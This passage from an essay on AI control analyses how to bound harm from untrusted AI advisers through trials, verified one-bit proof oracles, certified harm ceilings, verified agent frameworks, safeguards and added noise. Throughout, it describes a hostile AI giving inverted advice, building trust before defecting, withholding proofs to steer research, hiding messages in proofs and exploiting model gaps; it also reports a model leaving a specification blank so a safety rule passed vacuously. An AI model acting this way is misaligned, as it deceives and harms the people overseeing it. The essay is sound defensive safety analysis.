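| Bail scores, Dane County, first year | 7.2 | new crime | −2% (−16% to +13%) |
| Bail scores, Utah | 7.2 | new crime | +5% (−4% to +15%) |
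| Dropout label | 1.6 | graduation on time | +5% (−2% to +12%) |
| CONCERN icon | 1.6 | death in hospital | −36% (−47% to −22%) |
| ECG warning of death | 1 | death within 90 days | −17% (−30% to −1%) |
| ECG warning of a weak heart | 1 | death within 30 days | 0% (−16% to +17%) |

These trials don't show that shorter outputs have larger effects, because their outcomes aren't comparable and successful trials are more likely to become well known. Comparing outputs with the same number of bits is more informative. The dropout label and the CONCERN icon both have three values, but only the icon had a clear effect. Two trials tested one-bit warnings based on the same kind of recording. One warning led to fewer deaths, and the other made no detectable difference.

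The product from the bail example explains these results better. An output changes a person's outcome only if that outcome depends on the receiver's decision and the output changes that decision. Intensive care can determine within hours whether somebody lives, whereas bail seems to have very little effect on whether somebody commits a crime. Liu and colleagues describe a case where the second factor, how often the output changes the decision, was close to zero. In a large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers could use a tool that recommended the best programme for each unemployed person. They largely ignored it, so the quality of its recommendations hardly mattered.

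Before running a trial of the AI, an inspector can estimate how much the decision matters, which others may already have studied, and how often the receiver would change it. The PSA's poor results would have been less surprising if someone had first asked what bail achieves.

### What an average effect leaves out

All of these systems were trying to be accurate. Let a(w) be the answer that a tested system gives in circumstances w, and ∅ no answer. With L again standing for the loss, a trial measures

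E[L(a(W), W)] − E[L(∅, W)],

while somebody who fears a malicious AI needs

E[max<sub>y</sub> L(y, W)] − E[L(∅, W)].

Suppose the dam operator runs a trial over 2,000 nights and hears from the truthful adviser on a random half of them. On the thousand nights without advice, he keeps the gates closed, and about 20 floods cost him 20,000 million. On the other thousand, he loses nothing. He can correctly conclude that this advice saves him 20 million a night. But he can't learn from the trial that the inverting adviser would cost him 49 million a night more than no advice, because during the trial he never heard "stay closed" before a flood.

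He could fill the gap by choosing the answers at random, which would measure the random-answer baseline and give him a ceiling on the expected harm. But on some nights the experiment would make the dam overflow. In a hospital, the same experiment would send warnings about healthy patients and withhold warnings about dying ones while the doctors still trusted the system, and no ethics committee would allow it.

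An AI that deliberately stayed silent about the sickest patients could do more harm than the ECG trial's figures suggest. The trial's group without warnings included high-risk patients, but their doctors had no reason to find the silence reassuring. The trial randomly selected which patients could trigger a warning, so a doctor who heard nothing could put it down to the trial. Once a hospital uses the AI for everyone, a doctor may take silence to mean that the AI has checked the patient and found nothing wrong, and so look less closely.

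The same gap exists in the bail trials. The PSA always gives the same scores to people with the same age and record, so a court never saw a first-time offender with a score of 6, or a man with a long record and a score of 1. Nobody can tell from the trial what the court would have done in those cases. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County trial to look for better recommendation rules, which required extrapolating beyond the answers that the court received. It sought a new rule that would very probably do better than the old one. A malicious AI would choose a rule that does worse, and would prefer the cases where the extrapolation is wrong.

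Results also depend on who receives the answers, as the difference between Dane County and Utah shows. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats this as a problem of trial design. Using the Dane County data, it replaces the real judge with simulated ones who respond to the PSA in different ways and examines how the estimated effect changes. Similarly, a hospital that buys a warning system because of a trial done elsewhere is replacing the doctors in that trial with its own.

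A trial can also miss rare mistakes. If CONCERN made some disastrous kind of mistake once in 100,000 hospital stays, there would be only about a 28% chance of seeing it at all in the trial's 33,024 stays with icons. An honest system might make such a mistake so rarely that the average result is still a good guide, but a malicious AI that could recognise the right circumstances would make it every time they came up.

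Trials can put a limit on the worst case if they measure how much the receiver's decision can change, and not just how much the AI's advice changed. If the Dane County estimate is right and only 5% of arrested people respond to bail, even an AI that dictated every bail decision could change the rate of new crime by no more than about five percentage points, whatever its motive and however many bits it sent. But this limit covers only new crime. About three-quarters of people in the first analysis got a signature bond, and an AI that persuaded the court to demand cash from all of them could put many of them in jail while barely changing the crime figures.

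A trial's success can also make its results out of date. Utah's judges overrode most of the PSA's recommendations for release, which limited both the harm and the good that the recommendations could do. If a trial shows that an AI's warnings save lives, a hospital has good reason to tell its doctors to follow them, and future doctors will then follow them more often than the doctors in the trial did. An AI with harmful goals could give honest answers until doctors reached that point, and then start giving harmful ones.

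## Weighing safety against use: an AI whose only output is one verified bit

An AI can't win people's trust with honest answers and then exploit it if a reliable machine checks every answer before anyone acts on it. For most questions no such machine exists, but for mathematical proofs it has existed for decades. The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is a design that uses one to restrict a powerful AI. It takes its name from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. It works like this:

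1. People choose a theorem and write it in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact meaning.
2. The AI, sealed in its box, looks for a proof and passes its attempt to a checker.
3. The checker, a small program that people understand completely, tests whether each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines.
4. At a time fixed in advance, the checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid. It outputs 0 if the proof is faulty or the AI has submitted nothing.
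5. People destroy the proof unread.

The fixed time matters because an AI that could choose which second of the day to output the 1 could convey about 16 more bits. People destroy the proof because it is a long text written by an AI they don't trust.

### What the checker rules out

An oracle that simply answers "yes" or "no" can give either answer, whatever the truth is. The checker removes one of the possibilities.

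| | The theorem has a proof | The theorem has no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked oracle | yes or no | yes or no |
| Provability oracle | 1 or 0 | 0 |

A false 1 is impossible as long as the checker has no bugs and ZF has no hidden contradiction. A 0 means only that the AI didn't deliver a proof. There may be no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how a research version of Claude attempted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The model failed, but it improved a related result. Three months later the hypothesis had been proved, so anyone who had taken a 0 in August to mean "unprovable" would have been wrong.

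The AI still has some influence because it can choose to withhold a proof. If it can prove 30 theorems, it can send up to 30 bits by choosing which proofs to withhold. People who get a 0 will usually try a different question, so a hostile AI can steer their research by refusing to help with work it dislikes. They can prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance, but then they can't use one answer to decide what to ask next. They can also replace an AI that seems to be holding back, if they can tell a withheld proof from a hard problem.

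### From two policies to one theorem

The case for this design can be put as an argument between a supporter of oracles and a critic. The supporter starts with an AI sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link for its answers. The critic replies that the AI can still manipulate whoever is listening. The supporter then limits the answers to a few bits and suggests a question worth asking: which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI?

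If an AI is asked which of two policies to adopt, its one-bit answer is enough to do enormous harm. A hostile AI would name the policy that makes it easier for hostile AIs to take over, including ones that nobody has built yet. It wouldn't have to communicate with them, because it could work out what would help them. Nobody could check the answer beforehand, and people who followed the wrong policy might not get to try the other.

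The supporter therefore narrows the proposal to a single verified bit. The critic accepts that this might be safe but considers it useless for protecting the world. The supporter suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and the critic asks how knowing that would save anyone. In the critic's experience, the hard part of AI safety theory is working out which theorem to prove. Researchers hardly ever need to settle an exact statement and fail to do so within days. The critic guesses that such an AI would have advanced some branches of mathematics by decades, but safety theory by only a few weeks.

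That guess reflects one very abstract kind of research. Engineers who need a proof that a control program stays within set limits can often state exactly what they want to prove, so the box would be more useful to them.

The supporter's last suggestion is to let the AI propose theorems as well as prove them. This would make the box much more useful, but the AI's output would no longer be limited to one bit. A statement of 200 letters and spaces can carry about 950 bits. The checker would still guarantee that every theorem was true, but the AI would choose which truths people heard. Suppose it offers the dam operator a new control program that never opens the gates, even when he orders it to. The AI could still include a valid proof that the program never opens the gates without his order.

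Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommended mathematical oracles as a practical subject for safety research. They thought flaws in such an oracle carried little risk while people used it only for mathematics. The same flaws could be dangerous inside a larger, more generally capable system, which might exploit them to give answers that its users couldn't easily verify.

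### Why a useful answer must have consequences

An answer is useful because of what it changes. If the dam operator did the same thing after every answer, no answer could save him any money. Let y\* be the best answer in circumstances w and y any other answer. With L again standing for the loss, hearing y\* instead of y saves him

L(y, w) − L(y\*, w).

An AI that gives y instead of y\* costs him exactly as much as the right answer is worth to him, which is 1,000 million on a flood night. If an unchecked oracle can give either answer, anything that makes its right answers worth more to him also makes its wrong ones cost him more, and the number of bits in its output limits neither amount.

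A checker can separate the two, because it blocks some of the wrong answers. Suppose engineers have a perfect mathematical model of the dam's river. Every evening, the model and the latest measurements imply either that the river will flood that night or that it won't, and the AI can prove whichever is true. The operator must decide which of the two statements to submit, and what to do if he gets a 0.

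| Theorem submitted | After a 1 | After a 0 | Cost per night if the AI cooperates | Cost per night if it withholds every proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No flood tonight" | gates stay closed | gates open | 0 | 49 million |
| "Flood tonight" | gates open | gates stay closed | 0 | 20 million |

If he submits "no flood tonight", a hostile AI can't make the dam overflow, because he keeps the gates closed only when he has a proof that this is safe. But it can stay silent and make him waste water every dry night, which costs 29 million a night more than having no AI. If he submits "flood tonight", silence leaves the gates closed, as they would be without an AI, so a hostile AI can do no worse than fail to help. A cooperative one saves him the full 20 million.

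So it is possible to keep the useful effects and block the harmful ones. This requires that the action after a 1 be right whenever the theorem is true, and that after a 0 the receiver do whatever they would have done anyway. The output is one bit in both rows of the table, so the improvement comes entirely from the question and the operator's instructions.

Real river models contain mistakes, and a valid proof about a mistaken model can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the model wrongly implies a flood on 1% of nights, all of them dry. A hostile AI that knew this could prove "flood tonight" on only those nights and stay silent on the rest, and the checker would approve every proof. The operator would lose 20.5 million a night on average, half a million more than with no AI.

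### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

The same arrangement works for many questions outside pure mathematics. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". For example, fitting a school's lessons into a week without clashes may be very hard, but anyone can check a finished timetable. An AI could pass its timetable to a checker, which would output 1 if there were no clashes and then discard the timetable.

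The school would rather have the timetable itself. It could build one by asking one question at a time, as a user could get a program from a yes-or-no oracle, starting with whether any timetable without clashes has mathematics first on Monday. But the AI could return a 0, meaning "no", when such a timetable exists, and so choose which timetable the school ends up with. To prevent this, the checker must be able to confirm a "no" as well as a "yes".

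Interactive proofs make this possible. The checker puts unpredictable questions to a prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a guest says that two wines taste different, and his host can't tell them apart. The host secretly picks one at random, pours it and asks which it is. If the wines are identical, the guest can only guess, and his chance of getting 20 rounds right is less than one in a million. A theorem extends this to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A fast checker can verify the answer to any of them by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover, with a negligible chance of error.

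The school could then ask for the clash-free timetable that comes first in alphabetical order, so that there is exactly one right answer. Even if that timetable takes 10,000 bits to write down, the AI can only supply it or refuse, whereas an unchecked oracle can lie with a single bit. Safety depends more on how many bits the AI is free to choose than on how many it outputs.

Relying on such a system has several drawbacks. The AI might need far more computing power to answer the checker's questions than to solve the original problem. It can still refuse to cooperate. People also need an exact mathematical definition of what they want, which exists for a timetable but not for "a policy that protects the world from dangerous AI". Somebody might be able to write one for a microscopic machine, because the laws of physics are mathematical. But if the definition left out something important, the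 first design that satisfied it could be dangerous even though the AI did not choose it.

Some problems whose solutions are easy to check are dangerous to solve, such as finding security holes in software or breaking encryption. The checker protects users from a dishonest AI, but it doesn't stop them from using a correct solution to harm others.

Another objection concerns the technology needed to build the box. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, anyone able to build a strong enough prover could use the same methods outside the box.

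### The Riemann hypothesis gets its 1

The supporter's example is no longer hypothetical. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

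The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Much of the procedure resembled the provability oracle's. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

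Checking the statement is as important as checking the proof, because a proof checker can't verify that a formal text means what people think it means. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper about another AI result, on the equations of fluid flow. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the result's Lean proof didn't correspond to the written proof published with it.

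Alpöge published no written version of his proof, which would run to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). So for the moment most mathematicians have little more than the one bit the provability oracle would have given them.

The practical effects so far support the critic. Many results that assumed the hypothesis are now better supported, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that a better estimate of how many primes there are doesn't help anyone break RSA encryption. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that the result is very useful yet and notes that Alpöge guided the AI for months.

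The strongest reactions were to the AI's ability rather than to the result about prime numbers. Yudkowsky was alarmed that an AI could prove it at all, when only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. A 1 from a provability oracle would also reveal something about the AI's abilities, and governments and rival companies might respond mainly to that rather than to the theorem.

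### One "false" and many theorems

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had wider effects within its own field. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. ETH held that every other method also needs exponentially many steps, at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c > 0.

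On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-made algorithm that refutes this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, gives its running time, apart from a much smaller factor, as

2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>.

As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, implies ETH, so it is false too.

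Researchers had spent 27 years proving theorems that began "if ETH is true" or "if SETH is true". *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) counted SETH among the popular assumptions behind "a plethora of lower bounds", which are proofs that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time. One theorem was that if ETH was true, trying every set of k people was essentially the best way to find k people who all know each other in a group of n.

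A single verified "false" removed the support for all these conclusions. As Fortnow points out, it didn't make the conclusions false. There may still be no better way to find the k people, but ETH is no longer a reason to think so. One bit could affect so many results because researchers had already based them on ETH.

Computer users haven't noticed any difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If the algorithm had also been fast on small puzzles, the verified bit would have been the same, but the result would have mattered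 to far more people.

### What is lost with the proof

A provability oracle would have reported that ETH was false without showing why. The actual proofs were public, so two researchers could post simpler versions within days, and Cook (2026) could report another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate AI refutation, is labeled "Human understanding: some parts", so there was still plenty to explain.

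Many mathematicians regard this understanding as the whole purpose of their work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The provability oracle would produce only true-or-false statements, and the medallists warn that producing such statements faster and faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow.

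Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He has a point about use, because a theorem can support other theorems even if nobody understands its proof. But people can learn much more from a proof they can read. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an earlier AI proof that human experts worked through, with implications that one mathematician called "staggering".

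An AI could also hide a message in a readable proof. If it could choose between two equally valid wordings in one line of every hundred, a proof of 17 million lines could carry 170,000 hidden bits, or about 21,000 characters of text. People could prevent this by asking for the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, which would leave the AI no choices. But the AI would then have to show that no shorter proof exists, which could be far harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

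## Limiting effects instead of information

Unlike the provability oracle's questions, most questions people want to ask an AI have no proof checker to verify the answers. An inspector who still wants a guarantee about harm can ask for limits on what the answers do. She can demand a proven upper limit on the harm from each permitted answer, a safer receiver, or random noise between the AI and the receiver. When the harm is itself a quantity of data, counting bits is the right method, and she can cap the data.

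### A ceiling for every answer

Let w again stand for the circumstances in which the AI answers, as a world model describes them. The inspector asks for a proof that, for every permitted answer y and every w,

P(harm | do(y), w) ≤ ε,

where ε is a stated figure such as one in 100,000. With that proof in hand, the AI's knowledge and motives no longer matter. Whatever rule it uses to pick answers, its overall chance of causing harm is an average of numbers that never exceed ε. The ceiling of N times the random-answer baseline grows with the length of the list, but this one doesn't, so a million certified answers are as safe as two. Over k questions, the chance of any harm is at most k × ε, provided that w includes whatever the earlier answers changed, such as the level of the reservoir.

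The dam's answer set fails this test. If harm means water coming over the top, "open" passes, but "stay closed" leads to harm with probability 1 on a flood night. The 2% average over all nights doesn't help, because the AI can choose which nights to answer "stay closed".

The inspector could make the AI's permission to decide depend on something she can measure. Suppose a river gauge reads high on 10% of nights, including every night that ends in a flood. A relay opens the gates whenever the gauge is high, and the AI decides only on the other nights. Overflow is then impossible, whatever the AI answers. The relay also opens the gates needlessly on the 8% of nights when the gauge is high and no flood comes, which costs 4 million a night on average.

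But the AI has become useless. No flood comes on the nights it still controls, so the best it can do is answer "stay closed" every time, and the relay alone would achieve the same cost of 4 million. An inverting adviser would raise the cost to 49 million. The AI was valuable because it could tell which high-water nights would end in a flood, and the certificate takes that choice away from it. Certificates suit questions where some answers are much more beneficial than others but none does much damage, such as which of several licensed medicines to test next.

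Much also depends on how the certificate defines harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests a comparison with inaction, such as a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. By that definition, "stay closed" always passes, because an operator without advice keeps the gates closed anyway. The AI stays within its limit even if the valley floods. This definition is reasonable if the AI supplements the operator's own gauge, but much less so if he sold the gauge when the AI arrived.

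### Proving a ceiling for software

For some software, engineers can prove that a particular effect will never occur. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send messages or move money. An ordinary program called a framework connects the two, receiving each action the model requests and either carrying it out or refusing it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework without assuming anything about the model.

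The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The code represents the AI as a procedure with no body, declared only to return a value of the type "Action". This type defines the forms an action can take, such as reading a file or calling a tool. Since nothing in the code restricts which action the procedure returns, Dafny accepts a safety claim only if it holds for every action the type allows. The proof therefore covers actions that testers might not think to try, including those chosen by an AI far cleverer than its designers.

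The proof compares two machines. One is an abstract description of the framework, and the other describes the framework's actual operation. Moon and Varshney prove that no sequence of actions can make the abstract machine break the safety rule. The two machines start in matching states, and for every step the framework takes, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action and a matching effect. If the framework ever broke the rule, the abstract machine would have to break it at the same step, which it can't.

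Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an action type with four forms. The rule lets the AI read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python so people can run it.

The method could prevent one of the dam's failures, the overflow after eleven nights of correct advice to keep the gates closed. A small program between the AI and the motor could count consecutive closed nights and open the gates after ten, whatever the AI answers. The rule refers only to the answers and a counter, so Dafny could check it for every possible sequence of answers. Somebody would have to establish separately that the reservoir can hold ten nights of water, which depends on its construction and the rainfall.

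#### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee holds only if every outside effect available to the AI passes through the typed interface and appears in the model, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover a fault in the operating system that lets the AI bypass the interface. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend running a verified framework inside a separate sandbox. At the dam, an inspector would look for a maintenance port on the gate controller, or a second screen where the operator reads the AI's reasons.

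The interface also has to be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the proof rules out few effects, because the AI can still run commands.

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation. Their rules can refer to an action, its details and the state of the system, but not to what a text means to the person who reads it. This is a large exclusion for an oracle, because "Stay closed" is permitted every evening, whether or not a flood is coming. If the rule just lists the permitted answers, a verified program between the AI and the operator guarantees only that he receives one of two answers, which is the same limit on information he started with.

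A proof can also succeed because its rule applies to nothing. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write most of the specifications and proofs. They normally hid the framework's code from the step that wrote the safety rule, so that the rule couldn't just describe whatever the code did. In a comparison run, on a program that didn't fit their template, they let the model see the code, and it left the relevant record blank. The rule covered every item in that record, so it was true because there were no items, and both Dafny and three automatic checks on the specification accepted it. An inspector should therefore ask for a demonstration in which the program refuses a forbidden action.

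Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Each of Moon and Varshney's four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds. PocketFlow is tiny, but there is also evidence from larger software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

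### What the world model has to contain

To certify the dam's gates rather than a file system, the inspector needs a model of the river and the people beside it. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model that predicts what would happen after each of the AI's outputs, in enough detail to express the safety specification. The model needn't describe everything. For example, a model for preventing overflow can leave out the price of electricity. But if the specification also covers losses on the power market, the model must include the trader whose computers buy when the dam's log shows "open".

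Leaving something relevant out of the model does more damage than getting a number slightly wrong. Suppose the dam had 1,000 side channels and the AI chose which one to release water into. Each night an angler stands in one of them, chosen at random. A model that omits his position gives each channel a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning him. This is correct on average, so if the limit is 1 in 1,000, every answer is certified. But an AI with access to a camera can pick his channel and drown him for certain. The certified figure was a random-answer baseline because it averaged over his position, which the AI could see. The AI could therefore multiply the risk by 1,000, the number of possible answers.

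If a model leaves out a whole pathway to harm, even its estimate of the average harm is wrong. For example, a model of Knight Capital's servers that left out the old Power Peg code would have assigned zero probability to the reused flag starting that code.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible. People are the hardest part to model, because an accurate, understandable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI. The model can instead list the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must prove that the ceiling holds for each one. If the angler's position is treated this way, every channel fails, as it should.

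This caution can easily make the list of possibilities too long. If the model allows for an operator who does the opposite of what he hears, either answer can flood the valley, and the inspector cannot issue a certificate. To issue one, she has to rule out some behaviour, and the guarantee is then only as reliable as her reasons for doing so.

World models also vary in how much trust they deserve. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A black-box simulator is level 1. A causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and one proved to follow from the laws of physics is level 4. One system can combine levels, so the dam might have a level 4 model of its gate motors and a much weaker one of its operator.

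Errors in the model also add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ on each of n nights, a guarantee proved within it holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>.

If the model is wrong on one night in 1,000, the guarantee over a year is only 69%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one night in 36,000. The figure for δ must also hold whatever the AI does, because an AI that recognised where the model is likely to be wrong could steer towards those cases.

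Some people object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world, usually unstated. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This last reply doesn't help much in the dam example, because an AI could cause a disaster there by recognising one flood and saying two words, which takes far less understanding of the world than proving that no disaster can happen.

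### Where ARIA's programme stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme of that name has £59 million. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people model the relevant part of the world and then prove a limit on the probability of serious harm from another AI. He wanted the models to cover every causal pathway by which a particular use of AI might do harm, and human teams would audit them. If the proof failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

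The programme has since moved away from that goal. In November 2025 it stopped its search for a team to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning, which would have received £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical equipment.

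Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that countries have become less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has given £22 million to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

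Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. She still lists water operations as a possible later use, but for now the inspector at the dam can't expect ARIA to supply a tested method for certifying advice about a river. The existing projects on physical systems will end as planned, though a few may be extended.

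### Making the receiver safer

An inspector who can't prove that an answer is harmless may still be able to reduce the harm it does. She can look for ways to do so by asking what happens automatically and who can stop it. Suppose the dam's owners build an emergency channel that carries floodwater around the valley, and a lower pond that catches water released by mistake. If these cut each loss to a tenth, the loss from the inverting adviser falls from 69 million a night to 6.9 million, even though the answer still carries one bit.

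The safeguards work regardless of the AI's knowledge or goals, as long as it can't disable them. Even with no AI advice, they cut the operator's losses from 20 million a night to 2 million. The truthful adviser can then save him only 2 million a night, so the safeguards reduce the AI's possible benefit as well as its possible harm.

Safer surroundings don't necessarily make the AI more worth asking. Suppose the operator thinks the AI inverts the truth with probability p and otherwise tells the truth. Asking then costs 69p million a night on average and not asking costs 20 million, so asking is worthwhile if p is below 29%. If both losses are cut to a tenth, asking costs 6.9p million and not asking costs 2 million, so the threshold is the same. The table shows what happens if the owners build only one of the safeguards, with all costs in millions a night.

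| Safeguard | Cost without advice | Cost with the inverting adviser | Asking pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 69 | 29% |
| Channel and pond | 2 | 6.9 | 29% |
| Channel only | 2 | 51 | 4% |
| Pond only | 4.9 | 24.9 | 20% |

The emergency channel deals with the worst disaster, but it also makes the AI's potential benefit much smaller relative to the harm it can do. Once floods cost little, the operator has little use for warnings, but a bad adviser can still make him waste water on every dry night. If the pond were the only safeguard, an operator without advice would open the gates every night, at a cost of 4.9 million. Either safeguard changes what he would lose without advice, so the inspector has to work out that loss before she can say what the AI adds.

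People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a safety record for self-driving cars could become invalid if other drivers became more aggressive around them. If families built houses along the emergency channel, a flood there would no longer cost only a tenth of what it used to.

### Adding noise

Another restriction weakens the link between the AI's answer and the receiver. It comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing the people in them. A system is differentially private if changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor. Adding random noise achieves this, because any result could then have come from the records with or without the change.

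For an oracle, the AI's answer takes the place of the person's record. Suppose a device between the AI and the dam operator flips the answer on a quarter of nights, chosen at random. Let a be the probability of some event if the operator hears "open", and b its probability if he hears "stay closed". The probability of the event is then

¾a + ¼b if the AI answers "open", and

¼a + ¾b if the AI answers "stay closed".

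Each term in one line is at most three times the matching term in the other, so the AI's choice can change the probability of any event by at most a factor of three. This holds for floods, bankruptcies and things nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require a world model. The limit applies only if the answer reaches the world solely through the device and the AI can't predict the flips. An AI that could predict them would give the opposite answer on nights when the device was going to reverse it.

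The noise also bounds the ratio of any AI's average cost to a fair coin's. The operator hears each answer with a probability of at most three quarters, which is 1.5 times its probability under the coin. The coin costs an average of 34.5 million a night, so no AI can average more than 51.75 million, which is exactly what the inverting adviser costs.

The noise also corrupts good advice. Even with a truthful adviser, the operator now gets the wrong answer on a quarter of nights. His costs are 17.25 million a night, only slightly less than the 20 million a night of not asking. On one flood night in four, water comes over the top even though the AI gave the correct warning. The table shows the costs at other rates of flipping, in millions a night.

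| Answers flipped | Largest change in any probability | Truthful adviser | Inverting adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 0 | 69 |
| 1% | 99 times | 0.69 | 68.31 |
| 10% | 9 times | 6.9 | 62.1 |
| 25% | 3 times | 17.25 | 51.75 |
| 50% | none | 34.5 | 34.5 |

At every noise level in the table, a hostile AI causes a greater expected loss than no AI, because even pure noise leads to an expected loss of 34.5 million when the operator follows it. Noise also makes the AI harder to justify. At a noise rate of 25%, consulting it is worthwhile only if the chance of an inverting adviser is below 8%, compared with 29% without noise. This rate cuts the channel's capacity by four-fifths, from one bit to about 0.19 bits, but cuts the worst expected loss by only a quarter.

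Noise works better in statistics because errors cancel over many answers. Suppose 10,000 people answer an embarrassing question, and each flips their answer with a probability of a quarter. If the true answer is "yes" for 10% of them, about 30% will say "yes". A statistician who knows the flipping rate can use that 30% to estimate the true figure, usually to within two percentage points, but still can't be sure about any one person. The dam operator has to act on a single answer each night. If he asked the same question many times and took the majority answer, he would get good advice again, but a hostile AI would also regain its influence.

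The protection also weakens when harm builds up over several answers. Each answer can multiply the ratio by three, so over eleven nights it can reach 3<sup>11</sup>, or 177,147. An AI that tries to overfill the reservoir by answering "stay closed" every evening now gets eleven closed nights in a row on only about 4% of its attempts. But it can keep trying, and if a single open night empties the reservoir, the overflow comes after about 91 nights on average instead of eleven. The verified counter would prevent the overflow altogether.

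Noise is most useful where a random answer would be nearly harmless and no single answer matters much. If a random answer has a one in a billion chance of causing harm, tripling that risk still leaves it tiny. But if a hospital uses an AI to choose among 1,024 licensed medicines, giving random answers most of the time would also discard most of the AI's advice.

### Capping volume when data is the harm

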